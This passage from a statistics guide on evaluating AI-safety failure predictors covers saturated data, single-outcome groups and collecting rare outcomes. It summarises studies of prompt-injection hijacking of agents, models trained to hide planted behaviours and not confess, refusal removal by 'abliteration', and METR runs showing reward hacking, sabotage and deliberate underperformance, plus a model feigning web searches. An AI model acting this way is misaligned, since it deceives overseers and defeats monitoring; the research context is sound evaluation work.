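The simplest fix for near-saturated data is to swap the labels, so that the metric measures how well the predictor finds the rare outcome. In the last column of the ranking table, average precision ranges from 0.013 to 1 instead of 0.923 to 1. The rule that flags everything finds none of the safe cases, so its F1 falls from 0.99 to 0. The example predictor's F1 is 0.11, because only 3 of its 52 unflagged prompts were safe.

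The swap also requires reversing the score so that low risk ranks first. Average precision then depends mostly on the prompts with the lowest risk scores, so it suits a developer deciding which prompts can skip review. Someone who wants to know whether the highest scores identify the worst prompts needs a different measure, such as graded severity.

Having few positives, which are now the safe cases, is still a problem after the swap. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) show in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* that, in large samples, a random score has an average precision equal to the prevalence of the positive class. With four positives in 200, random scores have a mean average precision of 0.044, more than twice the prevalence of 0.02, because a positive that lands near the top by luck raises the result sharply. About 2% of random scores put a safe case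 first, which gives an average precision of at least 0.25. It is therefore better to compare a result with many simulated random scores than with the prevalence.

In the all-failure set, changing the metric only turns a perfect score into an undefined one. The undefined score is less misleading, but it gives no information about the predictor.

### Subtracting or dividing out the prevalence

Lift is precision divided by prevalence. A lift of 1 means that flagged cases fail no more often than average. In the 200-prompt example, precision is 147/148 and prevalence is 98%, so the lift is 1.014. Precision can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible lift is 1/0.98, or 1.020. A reader used to lifts of 5 or 10 would dismiss a lift of 1.014. With safe cases as positives, the lift is 2.9 and the highest possible lift is 50.

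Su and colleagues rescale average precision so that a random score gets about 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

rescaled AP = (AP − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence)

With failures as positives, the example ranking gets 0.51, the average random ranking 0.02 and the perfectly wrong one −2.9. These numbers are much easier to interpret than 0.990, 0.980 and 0.923, but they contain the same information. Dividing by 0.02 also magnifies the sampling error fiftyfold.

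*Master your Metrics with Calibration* uses a related measure, precision gain. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) points out that its value stays the same when the prevalence changes. A little algebra shows why:

precision gain = (precision − prevalence) / ((1 − prevalence) × precision) = 1 − false positive rate / sensitivity

Prevalence cancels out of precision gain, which in the example is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 0.67. But the 25% false positive rate comes from one false positive among four safe prompts, and its exact 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 81%. Over that range, precision gain falls from 0.99, nearly perfect, to −0.07, slightly worse than chance.

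On an all-failure set, precision is always 100% and lift is always 1, so neither is evidence of whether a predictor is good or poor. The rescaled average precision and precision gain are undefined.

### Precision at a stated prevalence

Developers usually care about precision in deployment, where failures may be far rarer than in the test. If sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, precision at any prevalence π is

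precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

The example predictor has a precision of 99.3% in the test. At a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives a precision of 2.9%. Across the interval for the false positive rate, that precision ranges from 0.9% to 55%, so four safe prompts are too few to tell whether most of the alarms reviewers see would be false.

The same adjustment works for F1. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, uses it to remove the effect of the test set's class balance. Before the adjustment, the example predictor's F1 is 0.85, lower than the 0.99 for a rule that flags everything. Adjusted to a prevalence of 1%, the predictor's F1 is 0.06 and the rule's is 0.02.

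*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. An agent is hijacked when instructions hidden in a tool's output, such as an email it reads, redirect it towards an attacker's goal. In test sets that also included normal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

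They then tested several detectors themselves. One, a logistic regression on the tools an agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. It flagged 77.1% of attacked runs and 19.2% of unattacked runs. About half the runs in their test data were attacked, so its precision was about 80%. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one.

Precision also depended on the choice of safe runs. The test included ordinary safe runs and "hard negatives", and the detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary runs and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A precision figure should therefore be reported with the attack rate and a description of the safe runs.

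Several of their other choices are worth copying:

- They fixed thresholds on training data, so the test results could not influence the threshold.
- They calculated average precision at each attack rate by reweighting all the runs. An earlier version had discarded attacked runs to reach the target rate, which made one interval almost 2.5 times as wide.
- They included a random scorer in the results. At a 2% attack rate, its average precision was 0.022, with 95% of random scorers between 0.019 and 0.027.
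- One detector flagged none of the 825 safe runs. They reported an upper bound of 0.4% on its false positive rate, and a precision of at least 77% at a 2% attack rate, alongside the observed 100%.

Abbasi and colleagues also report AUROC beside average precision, because researchers disagree about whether average precision is the better measure for rare outcomes.

An all-failure set has no false positive rate, so we can't calculate precision from it at a given prevalence. Setting the missing rate to zero would give a precision of 100% at every prevalence.

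### Log loss and the constant that wins

Some metrics score each case separately by comparing its predicted probability with its outcome, so they can be computed even when every case has the same outcome. Log loss is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Lower is better for both. Both are "proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

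Unlike AUROC, these scores depend on the probabilities themselves, not just their order. Baygin and colleagues constructed three sets of predictions that all had an AUROC of 0.825, although one was too cautious, one was about right and one was overconfident.

On single-class data, however, a proper score can't show whether the predictor separates failures from safe cases. Suppose the predictor gives flagged prompts in the all-failure set a 95% probability of failure and unflagged prompts 60%, for an average forecast of 88% and a log loss of 0.143. Forecasting 88% for every prompt lowers the log loss to 0.128, and forecasting 100% for every prompt lowers it to zero, the best possible score.

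The first comparison comes out the same way for any predictor. If every case failed, replacing varied forecasts with their average always lowers the loss, because −log(q) is convex. The same holds for the Brier score, and for both scores when no case failed. A predictor is therefore penalized for distinguishing between cases, even when those distinctions are correct.

When both outcomes occur, a predictor can beat a constant forecast, so the constant forecast's score belongs in the results table. In the 200-prompt example, always forecasting a 98% chance of failure gives a log loss of 0.098. That is far below the 0.693 from always forecasting 50%, but it requires no knowledge of the individual prompts. Forecasting the observed failure rates of 147/148 for flagged prompts and 49/52 for unflagged ones gives 0.087, an 11% improvement over the 98% forecast. Even this improvement is overstated,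 because those rates come from the same 200 prompts used to score the forecasts.

A constant forecast of 100% gets an infinite log loss if a single later case is safe, a problem that can't be seen in an all-failure set. For forecasts based on counts, adding half a case to each outcome can avoid this, so that 100 failures in 100 cases give a forecast of 100.5/101, or 99.5%.

### A preregistered forecast with a simple baseline

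Researchers at OpenAI used this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) to test forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehaviour. The study handles saturation well, but it forecasts failure rates, so it doesn't test whether a predictor can identify which conversations will fail.

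One comparison was between simulated deployments and OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which had led earlier models to misbehave. On the extremism prompts, four successive models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 all had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the test predicted no change each time. In actual use, the rate of extremist content rose about 18-fold, fell by a factor of 2.5, and then rose 5.6-fold, though it never exceeded 5 in 100,000 responses. The simulated deployments predicted the right direction all three times.

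For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour, along with their hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. They added half a case to each outcome in the data behind the forecasts, then scored each forecast by log loss against the counts in real traffic. The main baseline was a constant of the kind described above, which predicted that each category would keep the previous model's rate.

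The simulation didn't beat that baseline overall. It had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to the many categories whose rates barely changed. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer than the baseline in 8 of those. Without the baseline, readers would have seen only the strong correlation between predicted and actual rates (0.91 on a log scale, across three releases). Much of that correlation could exist because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others.

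Log loss has a drawback for comparing rare failures, because the penalty for forecasting half the true rate is roughly proportional to the true rate. For the same twofold error, the penalty is about 24 times as large for sexual content, at 110 per 100,000 responses, as for extremism, at 4.6. The researchers therefore used log loss for the registered tests and described individual errors as multiples. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted. In this failure, the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

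They also published how the results changed as they revised the analysis. After GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors, both favouring their method. One was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The p-value for beating the challenging prompts went from 0.13 in the first version to 0.006 in the second and 0.047 after the corrections. They say the last figure should not count as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05.

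## Handle groups that each show only one outcome

Combining the two example sets might look like a way to get both outcomes. The result is 200 prompts with 100 failures and 100 safe cases, so every metric has a value. But all the failures come from one system and all the safe cases from another. The predictor flags 80% of each set, so the combined odds ratio is 1. If it had flagged only 20 prompts in the no-failure set, the combined table would be:

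| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (all from system A) | 80 | 20 |
| Safe cases (all from system B) | 20 | 80 |

The odds ratio is now 16, but this isn't strong evidence for the predictor. Any difference between the two test sets, such as longer prompts in the first, could have produced it. Each system's data still show only one outcome.

Many mixed data sets have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Some models, tasks or harm categories always fail and others never do, so a predictor can do well only by identifying the group. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's 357 runs, a score that encodes only the task category has an AUROC of 0.96. They estimate that once an agent on a research or communication task reaches even a mild level of risk, it has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. Every run on those tasks ended in a violation, so this estimate can only reflect how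 soon violations happen.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Suppose all 50 runs of task A fail and all 50 runs of task B are safe. A predictor gives every run of A a score of 1 and every run of B a score of 0. Each of the 2,500 pairs of a failed run and a safe run contains one run from A and one from B, and the failed run always has the higher score, so the pooled AUROC is 1. Within each task, the AUROC is undefined because one outcome is missing.

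*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example from programming. Failure here means an unsolved task, not unsafe behaviour, but the arithmetic is the same. An agent tried two tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. If each run's score is its task's failure rate, every run of the first task scores 0.1 and every run of the second scores 0.9. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 82 compare different tasks, and the score ranks 81 of those correctly. The other 18 compare runs of the same task, so they are ties and each counts as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, while the AUROC within each task is 0.5.

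In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs that compare two runs of the same task. The within-task AUROC weights each task by its number of pairs, so a task with only one outcome has a weight of zero. With many tasks, w is tiny. For 500 tasks with five failures and five successes each, it is 0.2%. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that w is exactly zero when each task has only one run. However high the pooled AUROC is, it then can't show by itself that the predictor has any information beyond the task's difficulty.

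### Why single-outcome groups drop out of the slope

A regression can separate the two kinds of comparison by giving each group g its own intercept, called a fixed effect:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a_g + b·x

The slope b then depends only on comparisons within groups. In a group with only one outcome, the likelihood of the slope is flat, as in the all-failure set. The group's estimated intercept goes to plus infinity if every case fails and to minus infinity if none does. Fixed-effects logistic regression drops such groups for this reason, as *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect* (Beck, 2018) explains. One analysis of armed disputes between states lost 93% of its data this way.

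Conditional logistic regression removes the intercepts altogether. It takes the number of failures in each group as given and models which runs they were. If k of a group's n runs failed, the group's contribution is

e^(b × total x of the k failed runs) / Σ e^(b × total x of a set of k runs)

where the sum in the denominator covers every possible set of k runs. The intercept would multiply the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same amount, so it cancels. If k is 0 or n, there is only one possible set, and the fraction equals 1 at every slope.

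Because the intercept cancels, researchers don't need to measure what the members of a group have in common. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies* (2012) describes the method for pairs of twins, whose shared background is mostly unobserved. The same method works for pairs of runs. Suppose 30 tasks each have one flagged and one unflagged run. Both runs fail in 12 tasks, neither fails in 8, and exactly one fails in 10. If the flagged run is the one that fails in 8 of those 10, the odds ratio is 8/2, or 4, with a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 19. Adding 1,000 tasks in which both runs fail wouldn't change the estimate or the interval.

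Estimating the 30 intercepts directly would give an odds ratio of 16 instead of 4, because two runs per group are too few to estimate an intercept reliably. According to Beck, this bias is negligible with about 20 or more cases per group. Fixed effects then have the advantage of giving failure probabilities, which the conditional method can't do because it doesn't estimate intercepts.

The predictor's output must also vary within the group. Testing a predictor that uses only the prompt therefore requires larger groups, such as harm categories, that contain many different prompts.

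### How much agent failure predictors know about the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined five collections of agent runs with repeated attempts at the same tasks. They treated each combination of model and task as a group. Only 22% to 41% of the groups had both outcomes, and where they calculated the share, more than 99.9% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compared different groups. The largest collection has 80,036 runs of a programming agent with three Llama models:

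| Basis of the prediction | Pooled AUROC | Within-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The group's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The first row uses no information about the current run, yet has by far the highest pooled AUROC. The later rows leave out runs that had already ended, but that doesn't explain the improvement within groups. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-group AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

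In a second collection, of 67,074 runs by a stronger model, the within-group AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through turn 20. EarlyEval, a published failure predictor, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on these runs before the agent had done anything. Across 17 models in a third collection, failures were easier to predict for weaker models. The within-group AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

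These results cover only groups with both outcomes, and whether a group has both depends partly on how many times it was run. A task with a true failure rate of 90% has a 34% chance of showing both outcomes in four runs and an 88% chance in 20. Some groups that "always fail" would therefore have shown a success with more runs.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied seven recent models that each tried 500 programming issues once. Of 494,109 pairs of a failed and a successful run, 99.66% paired runs on different issues. A difficulty score based on how often 16 other models failed each issue had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the first 20 steps of the run reached only 0.62 to 0.63. All seven models failed on the same 64 issues, so 45% of all failures could not be compared with a success on the same issue.

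With one run per model, comparisons within an issue are between different models, so the choice of model is a second confounder. The predictors' within-issue AUROC was 0.60 to 0.61, but the model's identity alone gave 0.72. The predictors ranked a pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the failed run came from the generally weaker model, but only about 42% of the time when it came from the stronger one, so they had apparently learned to recognize weak models. Once Shi and Assunção accounted for difficulty and model, the predictors added nothing measurable.

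Bulut found a similar gap in mathematics. Using 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, he reconstructed a published result in which a probe on a model's activations predicted success from the first four tokens. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems whose outcomes varied enough, the AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

Information about the task can still help. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget and found that choosing tasks by estimated difficulty solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Stopping runs early required much better information about the run itself. On one collection, it helped only once the within-group AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

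A safety predictor that identifies risky categories could help a developer decide where to assign reviewers. But a list of past failure rates by category might do that just as well, so the predictor should be compared against it. If the predictor is meant to halt individual runs, the within-group result is the relevant one.

### Three models missing from a regression

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 harmful workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. Each request came in five languages and six versions, five of which added social pressure. The study used two system prompts, an "ethical" one that told the model to refuse harmful requests and a neutral one that did not. A response counted as harmful if the model used its tools to carry out the request.

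Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 gave no harmful responses in 6,480 trials each. The logistic regression gave each model its own intercept, so these three caused separation, and Bonás and colleagues dropped them. That left 174,928 of 194,368 responses, from 27 models. In these responses, the odds of a harmful response were 11.5 times as high with the neutral prompt (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1).

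The paper names the dropped models, so readers can see which ones the 11.5 applies to. Applying it to the most expensive models as a group would be a mistake, because three of the six in the top price tier were dropped. The exclusion also changes the effect in percentage points. Across all 30 models, the harmful rate rose from 2.76% with the ethical prompt to 13.64% with the neutral one, a difference of 10.9 points. Across the remaining 27, the difference is about 12.1 points.

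For the three dropped models, the data limit the effect in percentage points but not the odds ratio. Even if each of the 108 requests counts as only one case, the 95% upper bound on each model's harmful rate is 2.7%. So the neutral prompt is unlikely to add more than about 2.7 points on requests like these.

A supplementary analysis compared harmful responses in Hindi and English under the ethical prompt, and kept the three models by adding half a case to each cell of their tables. A model with no harmful responses in either language then has an odds ratio of 1, as if the test had found no difference between the languages. In the top price tier, the combined odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.19 to 3.36, and these three models supplied about 40% of the weight. Without them, the ratio would be about 0.69, with an interval from 0.11 to 4.4. The half cases made the result look more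 precise than the data justified. Bonás and colleagues warn that rare events limit precision in this tier, and they base their conclusions about language on a different test.

That test compares each model's harmful rate in two languages, so it can include all 30 models. But when Hindi was compared with English under the ethical prompt, 12 of the 30 models had the same rate in both languages, mostly because both rates were zero. The standard version of the test discards such ties, so a model can be included without affecting the result.

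### Choosing how to treat these groups

| Method | What a single-outcome group adds | Which groups the slope describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional or fixed-effects logistic regression | Nothing | Those with both outcomes |
| Linear regression with fixed effects | A slope of exactly zero | All, if the true effect is zero in single-outcome groups |
| Half a case added to each cell | An odds ratio set by the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases | All, but partly from artificial cases |
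| Logistic regression with random intercepts | An amount that depends on the assumed spread of the intercepts | All, if the intercepts are unrelated to the score |

Beck shows that linear regression only averages in zeros for the single-outcome groups, although some researchers prefer it because it seems to use all the data. He reanalysed a study of whether democracies are more likely to have leaders with graduate degrees. With all 1,146 observations, linear regression estimated the effect of democracy at 26.0 percentage points. Dropping the 190 observations from countries where no leader had such a degree raised the estimate to 29.5 points, close to the 29.7 points from logistic regression. Beck recommends reporting the linear result with and without the single-outcome groups, because the data can't show whether the effect in those groups is zero.

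Random-effects models assume that the group intercepts come from a common distribution, which keeps them finite, as a hierarchical prior does. The usual version also assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to the predictor. If the predictor tracks task difficulty, this assumption fails and differences between tasks affect the slope. For the combined table at the start of this section, the estimated odds ratio is 16 if the intercepts can't differ and about 4 if they can differ very widely, but neither estimate reflects a comparison within either system. Adding each group's average score as a predictor helps because the coefficient on the individual score then describes differences within groups, though it doesn't add information to groups with only one outcome.

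The dispute over drug trials with no events involves the same choice. *The identity of two meta-analytic likelihoods and the ignorability of double-zero studies* (Bohning and Sangnawakij, 2020) showed that such trials contribute nothing under two common models, including one that seems to use them. Chen and colleagues cite work that reached the opposite conclusion using the full likelihood, which also models how many events occur. *ZIBGLMM* proposes a model in which some of these trials come from a separate population with extremely low risk. That may realistically describe AI models that almost never produce a certain harm, but knowing that an AI model belongs to such a population doesn't show how well a predictor would identify its rare failures.

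A conditional or fixed-effects slope is the clearest main result to report, along with the number of groups and failures it leaves out. A separate table can show the omitted groups' failure rates, exact bounds and share of cases flagged. It can also include the difference in failure rates between flagged and unflagged cases, although *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* notes that this measure has low statistical power.

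A separate table can also show that groups with the same failure rate differ in other ways. Bonás and colleagues gave each model 110 legitimate requests involving similar tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110, while Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Some of Claude Haiku's safe responses may therefore reflect a general reluctance or inability to use the tools rather than a judgement about the request.

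### Averages with undefined categories

Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 in each of six harm categories, and four other categories each have only one outcome. The average is 0.80 if the script skips the missing values, 0.68 if it replaces them with 0.5, and 0.48 if it replaces them with zero. Skipping them is the most defensible, provided that the report states that the average covers six of ten categories and lists the other four with their sensitivity or false positive rate.

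Skipping categories can distort comparisons over time. If a developer fixes all the failures in the categories where the predictor did best, those categories drop out and the predictor's average score falls, even though the predictor hasn't changed. A fair comparison uses only the categories that had both failures and non-failures in each test.

The average also depends on how the categories are weighted. Weighting by pairs gives a category with 50 failures and 50 safe cases about 25 times the weight of one with 1 failure and 99 safe cases. Equal weights give the single failure as much influence as the 50 combined. In Bulut's data, the average was similar whether weighted by failures (0.496) or by pairs (0.515). But a follow-up analysis of individual problems found early signs of failure in three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. These three had only 84 of the 2,178 failures,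 so they barely affected the average. In two of them, the failed attempts were much shorter than the successful ones. A plot of the separate AUROCs would show such exceptions.

### Cross-validation folds with one outcome

Cross-validation splits the data into folds and holds out each in turn, and a fold can also have only one outcome. With five folds, the earlier example of 196 failures and 4 safe cases must have at least one fold without a safe case. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues keep all runs of a task in the same fold so that the predictor can't benefit from having seen the task in training. This is good practice, but it makes single-outcome folds more likely because all the failures from a task that always fails go into one fold.

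A common workaround is to pool the scores from all the folds and calculate one AUROC, but the scores then come from differently trained predictors, which can bias the result. Suppose 196 of 200 cases are failures, each fold contains one case, and a useless predictor always outputs the failure rate in its training data. It outputs 195/199 when the omitted case is a failure and 196/199 when the omitted case is safe. Every safe case therefore gets a higher score than every failure, and the AUROC is 0 instead of 0.5. Bulut describes the same effect within a problem when each attempt's score is the success rate of the other attempts.

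Keeping all runs of a task in one fold allows a better calculation, because the same trained predictor then scores them all. The evaluator can count the correctly ranked pairs within each task and add up the counts across folds. Tasks with only one outcome have no pairs, so they need no special treatment.

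## Collect the missing outcome

Groups in which every case had the same outcome add nothing to the slope under any analysis, so a tester who wants a slope or an AUROC has to collect cases with the other outcome. Repeating the same test can be slow. If 99% of prompts produce a failure, it takes about 5,000 prompts to collect 50 safe cases, compared with about 250 if 80% do.

### Why cases near 50% are worth more

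For one case with log-odds η and outcome y (1 or 0), the log-likelihood is

y·η − log(1 + e^η)

Its first derivative with respect to η is y − p, where p is the probability of failure, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p). Reversing the sign of the second derivative gives the Fisher information about the log-odds, p(1 − p):

| Chance of failure | Information | Cases needed to match one case at 50% |
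|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

The failure rate doesn't have to be exactly 50%, since any rate between 20% and 80% keeps at least 64% of the maximum.

The same term determines the precision of the slope, as King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, point out. With n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged cases,

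standard error of the slope = √(1/(n₁p₁(1 − p₁)) + 1/(n₀p₀(1 − p₀)))

Suppose a flag multiplies the odds of failure by 4, and 80 of 100 prompts are flagged. If flagged prompts fail 99.6% of the time and unflagged ones 98.4%, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 2.5, too large for the estimate to be useful. If easier prompts lower the failure rates to 67% and 33%, the standard error falls to 0.53, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.4 to 11. Using 50 flagged and 50 unflagged prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.42.

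Choosing prompts by their flags doesn't bias the slope, provided the choice is random within each group. It does change the sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC, so calculating those requires weighting the groups back to their original shares.

### From a pilot to a stopping rule

A pilot can find a setting where both outcomes occur. The tester can vary the prompts (how openly they ask for harm, or how many attempts an attacker gets) or the strength of the system (by changing its safety instructions or using an older version of the model). Twenty prompts per setting give each estimated failure rate a standard error of at most 11 percentage points, which is enough to tell 50% from 95%.

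Some changes are too abrupt to produce both outcomes within a single setting, which the test needs. In the *History Anchors* scenarios, adding one sentence raised four models' rate of unsafe actions from zero to more than 90%. Running half the prompts with the sentence and half without would produce both outcomes, but the presence of the sentence would almost completely determine which one occurred. A weaker version of the sentence might produce both outcomes on its own.

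The next decision is how many cases of the rarer outcome to collect. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, stresses that this count matters more than the percentage: 20 events in 1,000 cases are a problem, while 200 in 10,000 may be enough. For a predictor with an AUROC near 0.70, the approximation used earlier gives these margins of error:

| Cases of each outcome | 95% margin for the AUROC |
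|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.23 |
| 20 | ±0.16 |
| 50 | ±0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.05 |

Testing can then stop when the rarer outcome reaches the chosen count. This rule depends only on the outcomes, so it doesn't bias the comparison of scores between failures and safe cases, whereas stopping as soon as the AUROC looks good would bias it. The rule slightly distorts the observed failure rate, because the last case always has the rarer outcome. If the 50th safe case arrives on the 250th prompt, an unbiased estimate of the safe share is 49/249, or 19.7%, instead of 50/250, or 20%.

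### Where the missing cases come from

| Source of the missing outcome | Question the AUROC answers |
|---|---|
| More runs of the same prompts | Does the predictor give higher scores to prompts on which this system fails more often? |
| Milder or harder prompts | Does it separate failures from safe cases across this wider range of difficulty? |
| Another model | Does it predict that model's failures? |
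| Safe and unsafe reference systems | Does it separate two systems that differ in a known way? |
| Planted failures | Does it recognize failures produced by this method? |

Changing the prompts keeps the system the same, but the new prompts may be so mild that anyone could tell them from the original ones. If the safe cases are cooking questions and the failures are requests for weapons, a keyword list would have a high AUROC. Small changes to the original prompts make a harder test.

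Adding outcomes from another model can be useless for testing a predictor that reads only the prompt. Suppose system A fails on all 100 prompts and system B fails on none of them. Each prompt gets the same score for both systems, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any such predictor. It is better to find a model that fails on only some of the prompts and compare the scores of the prompts it fails with those of the prompts it passes. Applying the result to system A then requires assuming that the same prompts are difficult for both that model and system A.

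### Finding failures with repeated runs

More runs of the original prompts avoid both problems, but they can be expensive when failures are rare. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied where to spend them. They ran 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark five times each on two models, then ran a separate test with 150 runs per prompt:

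| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Share of these hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% of prompts | 25.4% | 18.7% |

A classifier trained on the results of the first five runs ranked the prompts that had not failed, using each prompt's wording and meaning. A random 10% of these prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures. Much of the gain did not require a trained classifier. For Qwen, ranking each prompt by its similarity to the five failed prompts closest to it found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random selection, while the classifier found 2.5 times as many.

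Some of the hidden failures could be mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 responses. If the judge wrongly labels one in 1,000 safe responses as a failure, a prompt that never fails has a 14% chance of at least one apparent failure in 150 runs. It is therefore worth having a person check the failures that deeper testing finds.

If the tester gives more runs to the prompts that the predictor scores as risky, they will miss failures among low-scoring prompts and overestimate the predictor's sensitivity. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes how it arises when doctors use earlier test results to decide who gets the definitive test. To avoid it, the tester can give the extra runs to the top-ranked 10% and to a random tenth of the remaining prompts,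 then count each prompt in the random tenth ten times.

### Safe and deliberately unsafe versions of a model

When the unit is a whole model, a safe and an unsafe reference system together provide both outcomes. They can also provide the two success rates that Kaur's calculation for failed attack campaigns requires.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used such pairs in *When No Benchmark Exists* to validate SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of models when no labelled benchmark exists. One language model, the auditor, questions the target model over several turns. Another, the judge, grades each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The target's score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100. Their unsafe targets were "abliterated" models, made by removing the direction in a model's internal activations that produces refusals.

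They tested three model sizes on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios, with 10 runs each of the safe and abliterated versions at each size. The AUROCs were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 with their largest local model as both auditor and judge, and at least 0.89 with every combination of auditor and judge that they considered reliable.

Each of these AUROCs compares repeated runs of just two models. The scores can be used to distinguish a model from a copy without refusals, but that is a large difference. It remains untested here whether they could be used to rank 20 ordinary models or detect unsafe behaviour unrelated to refusing. Gautam and colleagues also limit their result to differences in refusal training.

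The evidence that scores stabilize after ten runs is weaker than it looks. For safe targets, a single run differed from the ten-run score by 8.3 points on average, and an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But leaving out one of ten runs always moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run score, so any scoring tool would show the same ninefold drop. If single runs vary this much, the standard error of a ten-run score is about 3 to 4 points.

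The study also found that the auditor can be too strong. When GPT-5 was the auditor, scores for the safe targets fell nearly to the bottom of the scale, and the differences between them shrank sharply. An attack that defeats every system is useful for finding weaknesses but not for comparing systems.

### Planted failures

Researchers can also train or instruct a model to misbehave, so that they know which cases are failures. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents describing them, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent tried to identify each behaviour.

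The method used to plant a behaviour had a large effect on whether the agent found it. With its best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs overall, but in 83% to 87% of runs on models where the behaviour was planted by training on documents. Testing only those models would have greatly overestimated the agent's overall success rate. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate resembles a sensitivity, and there is no corresponding false positive rate. To test a predictor of one particular behaviour, the models with the other 13 behaviours could serve as safe cases.

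Planting can also leave traces that have little to do with the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models trained on narrow topics with those of the original models. Differences on the first few words of unrelated web text were enough to reveal the topic. An agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only question the model. A predictor that reads activations could therefore get a high AUROC by detecting recent training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. A model trained the same way on harmless material is another useful control.

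A simpler way to collect failures is to instruct a model to misbehave. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs. It includes 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking, in which an agent gets around the rules of a task, and 1,505 runs in which researchers prompted the agent to sabotage the task, underperform or refuse. People reviewed 1,014 runs to confirm that they were benign. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for deliberate underperformance.

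METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious. They also all came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the collection covers 21 models, so a monitor could score better by recognizing that model's style. As a precaution worth copying, METR used a language model to remove mentions of the instruction to misbehave from the agents' reasoning, and ran the same editing procedure on the benign runs so that signs of editing would not identify the failures.

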